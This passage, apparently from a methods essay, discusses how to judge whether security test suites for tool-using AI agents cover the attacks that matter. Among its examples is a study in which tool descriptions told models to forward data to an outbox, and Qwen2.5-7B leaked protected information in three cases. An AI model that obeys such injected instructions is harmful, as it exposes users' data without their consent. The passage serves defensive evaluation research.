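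The formula assumes that the evaluator drew the scenarios at random, so it can't detect a biased selection. If the difficulty of the questions in a 50-question set has a standard deviation of 25 points, the formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 points in average accuracy from the choice of questions. But in the overconfidence experiments, accuracy on the chosen and random questions in Konstanz differed by almost 19 points. The experimenters could not have detected a gap that large from the answers to the chosen questions alone.

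### From 10,200 runs to 15 tasks

The number of distinct scenarios can be much smaller than it looks. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited one of their earlier experiments, which had recorded 10,200 runs of four small open models that used tools. The models read one of three versions of their tool descriptions. One version was clean, and the other two included instructions to forward what the model read to an outbox.

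The models ran with randomness switched off, so the same input always produced the same output. Ahmed and Abbas grouped identical inputs and found 180 distinct requests among the 10,200 runs: 15 tasks, each with three versions of the tool descriptions, given to four models. The records listed 150 task numbers, but many referred to the same task.

The variance within a scenario was zero, so repeated runs added no information. Each combination of model and description version averaged 850 runs but covered only 15 tasks. Treating those runs as independent would make the standard error about 7.5 times too small, even if the tasks were a random sample.

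Counting the labels in the records would also greatly overstate the variety of attacks and defences tested. The plan included attack texts from several families, and the records kept the family names, but the texts never reached the models. The records also had labels for different defences, but the models received identical prompts under each one.

The scoring rule had a more serious fault, because it depended on which condition was being tested. A program marked each run as hostile or not according to the version of the tool descriptions, and the grader could record a successful attack only in runs marked hostile. If a model used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the grader could count this as harmless with clean descriptions but as a successful attack with altered ones. Since runs with clean descriptions could never count as successful attacks, part of the apparent effect of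 the altered descriptions came from the scoring rule.

Ahmed and Abbas confirmed this by keeping the recorded behaviour fixed and changing only the mark. The verdict changed for 31 of the 180 requests. They then wrote a new rule based only on what the model did and what the user had authorised. Of 70 requests that the old rule had classed as successful or attempted attacks, 58 were authorised, harmless work.

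The new rule left three confirmed cases in which a model sent protected information to the outbox, and one in which it forwarded harmless weather information without permission. In all four, the model was Qwen2.5-7B and the tool descriptions had been altered. Another 84 requests, including all 45 to one model, had no usable result because the models' output did not meet the test's technical requirements. Ahmed and Abbas do not count these 84 as resistance to attack.

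The new rule still involved some judgement. Two reviewers, who did not know which condition each request came from, agreed with each other on all 96 usable requests but disagreed with the rule on four. The three confirmed leaks came from two of the 14 tasks in which a leak was possible. If the experimenters had left out those two tasks, they would have found no leaks.

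## What can be checked when no outside standard exists

The office agent's two-class suite omits memory attacks, but someone who has never thought of them would consider it complete. An external taxonomy could reveal the gap. The four approaches differ on whether authors can find their own omissions without one.

Even without an outside standard, checks can find some of the attacks missing from a suite. The usual checks compare the suite with something produced separately, such as an expert's list of attacks, another team's scenarios, a later test set or a deliberate attempt to break the evaluation. A comparison reveals attacks that only one side includes but not those that both missed, so it is more useful when the two sides have little in common.

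### Expert panels

Researchers who build questionnaires often ask experts to rate each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The *item content validity index*, or I-CVI, is the share of experts who give the item a 3 or a 4. If seven of eight experts rate a scenario relevant, its I-CVI is 7/8, or 0.875. The usual threshold for a panel of five or more is 0.78, so the researchers would keep this scenario. If only six of the eight rated it relevant, the index would be 0.75, and they would reword the scenario or drop it. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Feeling Safe During Surgery Scale* used this threshold and, for an excellent result, also required an average I-CVI of at least 0.90 across all items.

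Some researchers set a stricter cut-off, but with a small panel this may make no difference. *Development and validation of an assessment tool for public health emergency management* used eight experts to rate the items and a cut-off of 0.83. With eight experts, the index can only change in steps of 0.125, so this cut-off and the less strict one both accept an item with one dissenter and reject an item with two.

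The index can help identify scenarios that don't belong in a suite, such as the harmless prompts that one jailbreaking study had classed as forbidden political activity, but not scenarios that are missing. Suppose eight experts review the office agent's two-class suite and all rate every email and document scenario highly relevant. Each scenario's I-CVI is then 1.0, as is the suite's average, even though the suite contains no memory attacks.

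A related index sets a higher bar but has the same limitation. For *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, 42 panellists judged whether each item was necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary. The *content validity ratio* is

CVR = (N_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel and N_e is the number who call the item necessary. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero when exactly half do. The researchers required about 0.429, which corresponds to 30 of the 42. This index could help a team cut down a suite of fifty similar email attacks, since an expert might call all fifty relevant but only a few necessary. It still covers only the items on the list.

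Authors therefore also have to ask experts what is missing. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) plans to do this for a test of whether language models change their advice when new facts warrant it and hold firm when a user merely insists. At least eight independent experts are to rate the relevance of each scoring criterion, with 0.78 as the acceptable minimum, and to identify omissions and redundancies. Piran will report any unresolved omissions as limits on the test's coverage.

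The plan also divides the work so that no group is the only one to check its own work. A panel of two subject specialists, two representatives of affected people and two ethical or institutional reviewers writes the standards for acceptable answers. A second team then looks for flaws in those standards by introducing unforeseen actions, missing information and changed deadlines. Different people write the scenarios for developing the test and those for the final evaluation. Nobody rates answers to a scenario they wrote.

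None of this has yet produced a result. Piran offers a protocol, some simulations of its statistics, and a small study that used an older scoring scheme. Piran states that this study does not validate the new scheme. It is unknown whether the experts will name important omissions.

There are reasons to doubt that a panel of experts can certify coverage. Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, reviewed 72 reports on test development and found that authors often chose their experts somewhat arbitrarily and asked them imprecise questions. Beck classifies whether a set of items represents its domain as a question with a true answer that nobody yet knows objectively. How often a situation arises in a job, which is the counterpart of the attack mix, is the same kind of question. Averaging eight experts' guesses about how common memory attacks are does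 not produce a measurement, and if the experts contradict one another, test authors seldom have any basis for choosing between them.

This difficulty doesn't arise when an expert names a specific attack that the suite lacks. If one expert suggests that an outsider could plant false notes in the agent's memory, the authors can build that attack and see whether it works, without needing the other seven to agree. The authors should also collect each expert's list of attacks before showing anyone the suite, because people who have just read thirty email scenarios may find it hard to think of anything else.

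### Building the suite twice

In 1971 Lee Cronbach proposed a more demanding check, the *duplicate-construction experiment*. Two equally competent teams receive the same written definition of what a test should cover and the same rules for choosing and reviewing items. They build their tests separately, and the same people then take both. If the definition and rules determine the content, scores on the two tests should differ only by chance.

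Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, describes the same ideal but treats it as a standard for how clearly authors have defined the domain. Fitzpatrick considers this separate from validity, which concerns what the scores mean. If two teams get similar scores from security suites built to the same specification, the specification is clear enough for a stranger to reproduce the result. It may still be the wrong specification, just as suites built on one incomplete taxonomy can agree and all omit memory attacks.

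The specification has to be detailed for the experiment to work. Fitzpatrick endorses a list by the testing specialist James Popham, which includes rules for the content and structure of items, rules for scoring, the test directions and one or more sample items. For an agent suite, the equivalent would be the attacker's goals and access, the agent's tasks and tools, the criteria for failure and a sample scenario. The sample scenario is useful, but both teams may imitate it.

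Scenario variance determines how large a difference the authors should expect by chance. Suppose each team writes 40 scenarios, and within each suite the failure rates of individual scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

√(0.30²/40 + 0.30²/40) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. If the agent fails 12% of the time on one suite and 35% on the other, the gap is more than three standard errors and the teams have evidently understood the specification differently. They can then read each other's scenarios to find out where. A gap between 12% and 20% would be inconclusive, so with suites of this size the experiment can detect only large disagreements.

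Recht, Roelofs and colleagues came close to Cronbach's design in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original team's procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, which the researchers concluded were probably slightly harder. Models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too, so the ranking was more reproducible than the scores.

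CAISI's new attacks for AgentDojo are a looser parallel from security. They show how much a second team can change a score. But CAISI tailored the attacks to one model, so the two teams were not following the same instructions, and the result does not test how clear the original specification was.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Two teams from the same company may have attended the same training and read the same incident reports. If both use the same language model to draft scenarios, they may get the same ideas in different words. The teams should therefore compare the mechanisms of their attacks as well as the wording. The text comparison in *Adaptive Adversaries* was based on wording.

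### Estimating the attacks nobody listed

When two teams each list attacks, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the fish. Software engineers adopted the method in the early 1990s to estimate how many defects design reviewers had overlooked.

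Let the first team list n₁ attack mechanisms and the second n₂, with m in common. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n₂, estimates the share of all mechanisms that the first team found, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives

N = n₁n₂ / m

If the teams list 20 and 15 mechanisms with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain. The estimate is quite sensitive to the overlap:

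| Mechanisms in common | Found by at least one team | Estimated total | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The formula assumes that one team's success in finding a mechanism makes the other's neither more nor less likely. Shared training breaks this assumption and makes the estimated total too low, which is the more dangerous error because it hides missing mechanisms. If shared training raises the overlap from 10 to 12, the estimated total falls to 25 and only two mechanisms appear to be missing. The teams have together found fewer mechanisms than before, but their coverage looks better. If the teams instead agree in advance to divide the field, their overlap is small and the estimated total is too high.

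Even teams with nothing in common will usually get an estimate that is too low, because some mechanisms are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 40 mechanisms, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Each team, working alone, has an 80% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 18 mechanisms, and 13 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Since the teams have found 23 between them, they would estimate that about two are missing, but 17 are.

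Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same mechanism. One team may have written "false note in the agent's memory" and the other "poisoned search index". Counting these as one mechanism raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. The margin of error is also wide. For an overlap of 10, it is about seven mechanisms either way, by a standard approximation. An estimate of 30 is therefore best read as meaning that there are probably at least a few more mechanisms to find, and an estimate close to the number already found does not prove that the list is complete.

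The *Good-Turing estimate* needs only one collection of attacks, provided that it contains repeats. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method during their wartime codebreaking. If a collection has n observations and f₁ kinds occur exactly once, then

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Removing an observation from the collection removes its kind only if that kind occurs once. The share of observations that would have been new, had they come last, is therefore f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur once and n is the number of observations.

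Suppose volunteers attack the office agent separately and produce 200 successful attacks, which fall into 40 mechanisms, 12 of them seen only once. The chance that the next successful attack uses an unlisted mechanism is about 12/200, or 6%. That 6% could belong to one fairly common mechanism or to dozens of rare ones, so it doesn't determine how many remain unlisted. The statistician Anne Chao derived an approximate lower limit on that number from f₁, the number of kinds that occur exactly once, and f₂, the number that occur exactly twice. If nine mechanisms occur twice, the limit is f₁²/(2f₂) = 144/18 = 8, so at least eight more probably exist.

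Marcel Böhme applied this statistical approach to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He treated each random input from a fuzzer, the kind of program behind OSS-Fuzz, as a captured animal. Its species can be, for example, the path the input takes through the tested software. If a million inputs have exercised 50 paths exactly once, the next input has about a 0.005% chance of taking a new path. When a long run has found no vulnerability, that figure is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input will trigger one, because that input would count as a new species.

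The limit applies to inputs that the same fuzzer would generate, and an attacker may generate different ones. The method is harder still to apply to hand-written suites, because their writers decide how often each mechanism appears. COPEX has exactly five variants of each of its 25 attack types. No type occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be zero because of the suite's layout, regardless of its coverage. If every scenario in a suite used a different mechanism, the estimate would be 100%, which would be equally artificial.

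The method makes more sense for raw material the authors have not yet tidied, such as separate lists from many experts or the submissions to a competition. Even then, it is safer to count people than attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one participant submitted 63 versions of a template. Counting these as 63 observations would increase n and make the search look more thorough than it was. Neither estimate covers attacks that the organisers' rules excluded.

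### Later test sets

Authors who suspect they built a system to suit their own scenarios can write a second set and check whether the results hold. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that inspects each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a file or running a command, and then allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or refers it for review. Yang first wrote 300 scenarios and used them to develop the program's rules. On the current version of those scenarios, an early release with 22 rules gave the expected verdict in 44.3% of cases, and the next release, with 68 rules, did so in 94.0%.

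Results on a set that guided development in this way are weak evidence about attacks outside it. Yang therefore froze the rules and wrote another 630 scenarios, which covered more software tools and included about 95 disguised commands. But when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the evaluation. The resulting accuracy was 96.7%, though a comparison with other tools gives 95.4% on the same set, a difference of eight scenarios. Yang says the evaluation is not a test on unseen attacks.

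Neither percentage gives the frozen rules' accuracy on new cases before the repairs. If those rules had been right on 550 of the 630 scenarios (87.3%) and the new rules had corrected 59 of the 80 errors, the final figure would still be 96.7%. Repairing a system after a failure is sensible, but a scenario that prompted a repair can only confirm that the repair works.

Yang repeated both tests with the program's components switched off one at a time, and the second set revealed something the first could not. One component rewrites disguised commands in plain form before the program checks them against its rules.

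| | Missed attacks, first set | Missed attacks, second set |
|---|---|---|
| All components on | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Rewriting component off | 5.4% | 15.7% |

The component appeared useless on the first set because few of the 300 scenarios contained disguised commands. Yang could have noticed this omission without a second set by asking why such an important component made no difference.

The same experiment showed that neither set tests detection of multi-step attacks. Another component looks for attacks made up of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Switching it off changed neither result, because every scenario presents a single action without any history. Yang intended the second set to be independent of the first, but it had the same omission. Yang plans a further set of multi-step attacks.

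Any team can look for gaps in its suite with little effort by switching off defences. If disabling a defence against some threat leaves the score unchanged, either the suite doesn't test that threat or another defence is doing the same job. The method works only for threats that already have a defence. The office agent's developers never thought of memory attacks, so they would have had no memory defence to switch off.

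### Outside reference points and probes

Outside material may cover part of an evaluation even when no complete outside standard exists. In *AspisAI*, Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) used such material to check a program that tests whether an organisation meets several security and privacy standards at once. The program encodes 26 requirements and compares them with evidence the organisation submits. It is not an attack suite, but its evaluation had the usual weakness of one: the same author wrote the rules, the evidence and the correct answers.

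On this home-made test, the program reached the expected verdict in all 11 cases and found all three planted gaps. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues warn that such a test "risks a benchmark that cannot fail". They also note that finding planted gaps does not show that the program would find gaps nobody had thought to plant.

They therefore used two reference points they had not written, and did not adjust either after seeing the results. The first was NIST's published list of which requirements in different standards correspond. Four of the program's seven correspondences matched NIST's exactly, and the other three led to neighbouring requirements in the same family. The second was outside evidence about Prometheus, an open-source project. The program rated eight of ten controls compliant and flagged two problems: unpatched vulnerabilities in software the project relies on, and releases without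 a digital signature.

Both checks are better evidence than the perfect scores, but they cover little. With only seven correspondences, an exact match rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 90%. The authors themselves also judged the three near matches harmless. The second check shows that the program can handle evidence from elsewhere, but not that it found every problem, because there was no independent audit of Prometheus for comparison.

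The most informative check was a set of probes, inputs meant to break the program's logic. They exposed two defects that the five main criteria had missed. In numerical comparisons, the program could not distinguish missing evidence from evidence of failure. It also accepted whatever an organisation declared without requiring proof, so an organisation could pass by making false statements. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues concluded that their main evaluation had not been adversarial enough.

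The people who run an evaluation can find some of its defects by trying to make it fail. For the office agent, a probe might check whether the agent can pass a scenario by crashing, or whether the scoring rule misses a salary file pasted into the body of an email. A successful probe is firm evidence of a defect, but finding no defects is only weak evidence that the evaluation is sound, because the people who run it also chose what to try.

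### A procedure for a small team

Piran's plan calls for about 29,500 assignments in which a rater assesses a whole series of answers. A team of two or three people can't do that many, but it can run smaller versions of most of these checks. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work, and a team that runs out of time can stop after any of them.

1. Write a one-page specification before writing any scenarios. It should state the attacker's goals and access, the agent's tasks, what counts as a failure, and which known attacks the suite leaves out and why.
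2. Have each member list attack mechanisms alone before the group discusses them. Build scenarios from the combined list, record the overlap, and treat the capture-recapture estimate as a probable minimum.
3. Switch off each defence in turn and rerun the suite. Investigate every defence that makes no difference to the score.
4. Spend a day or two on probes, directed at the scoring rule as well as at the agent.
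5. Ask three to eight outsiders with different jobs to list attacks, and only then show them the suite. Collect relevance ratings if they are useful for pruning, but follow up every plausible omission, even if only one person named it.
6. Give the specification to someone outside the team and ask for at least 20 new scenarios. Run them once and record the score before repairing anything. After a repair, move the scenarios that prompted it into the development set.
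7. Commission a complete second suite from the same specification. This costs about as much as the original, so it is mainly worthwhile when buyers or regulators will rely on the score.

Step 6 needs a reasonable number of scenarios because outcomes vary widely between them. Piran likewise reports an overall score only when at least 20 independently written groups of scenarios support each component of that score. With only 20, the result will be imprecise, but it can still reveal a large discrepancy or an attack that the team had not considered.

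The limitations statement should report what each check found and appear next to the score, where a reader who looks only at the headline figure will see it. It should avoid calling the suite "comprehensive" or "representative" unless the authors have a sampling frame to support the word. "Independent" needs an explanation of who was independent of whom. For the office agent, with invented results, the statement might read:

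Two authors wrote the suite's 40 scenarios, which cover hostile instructions in emails and shared documents. The agent failed in 6% of runs. This figure does not estimate how often attacks succeed in use, because the authors chose the attack mix and have no data on how common each attack is. Working separately, the authors listed 20 and 15 attack mechanisms, with 10 in common. The overlap suggests that at least five more exist, and probably more, since the authors have similar training. An outside reviewer named attacks on the agent's memory, which the suite does not test. Another outsider wrote 20 more scenarios from the same specification, and the agent failed in 25% of runs on them before the authors made any repairs. These checks cannot identify an attack that nobody involved thought of.
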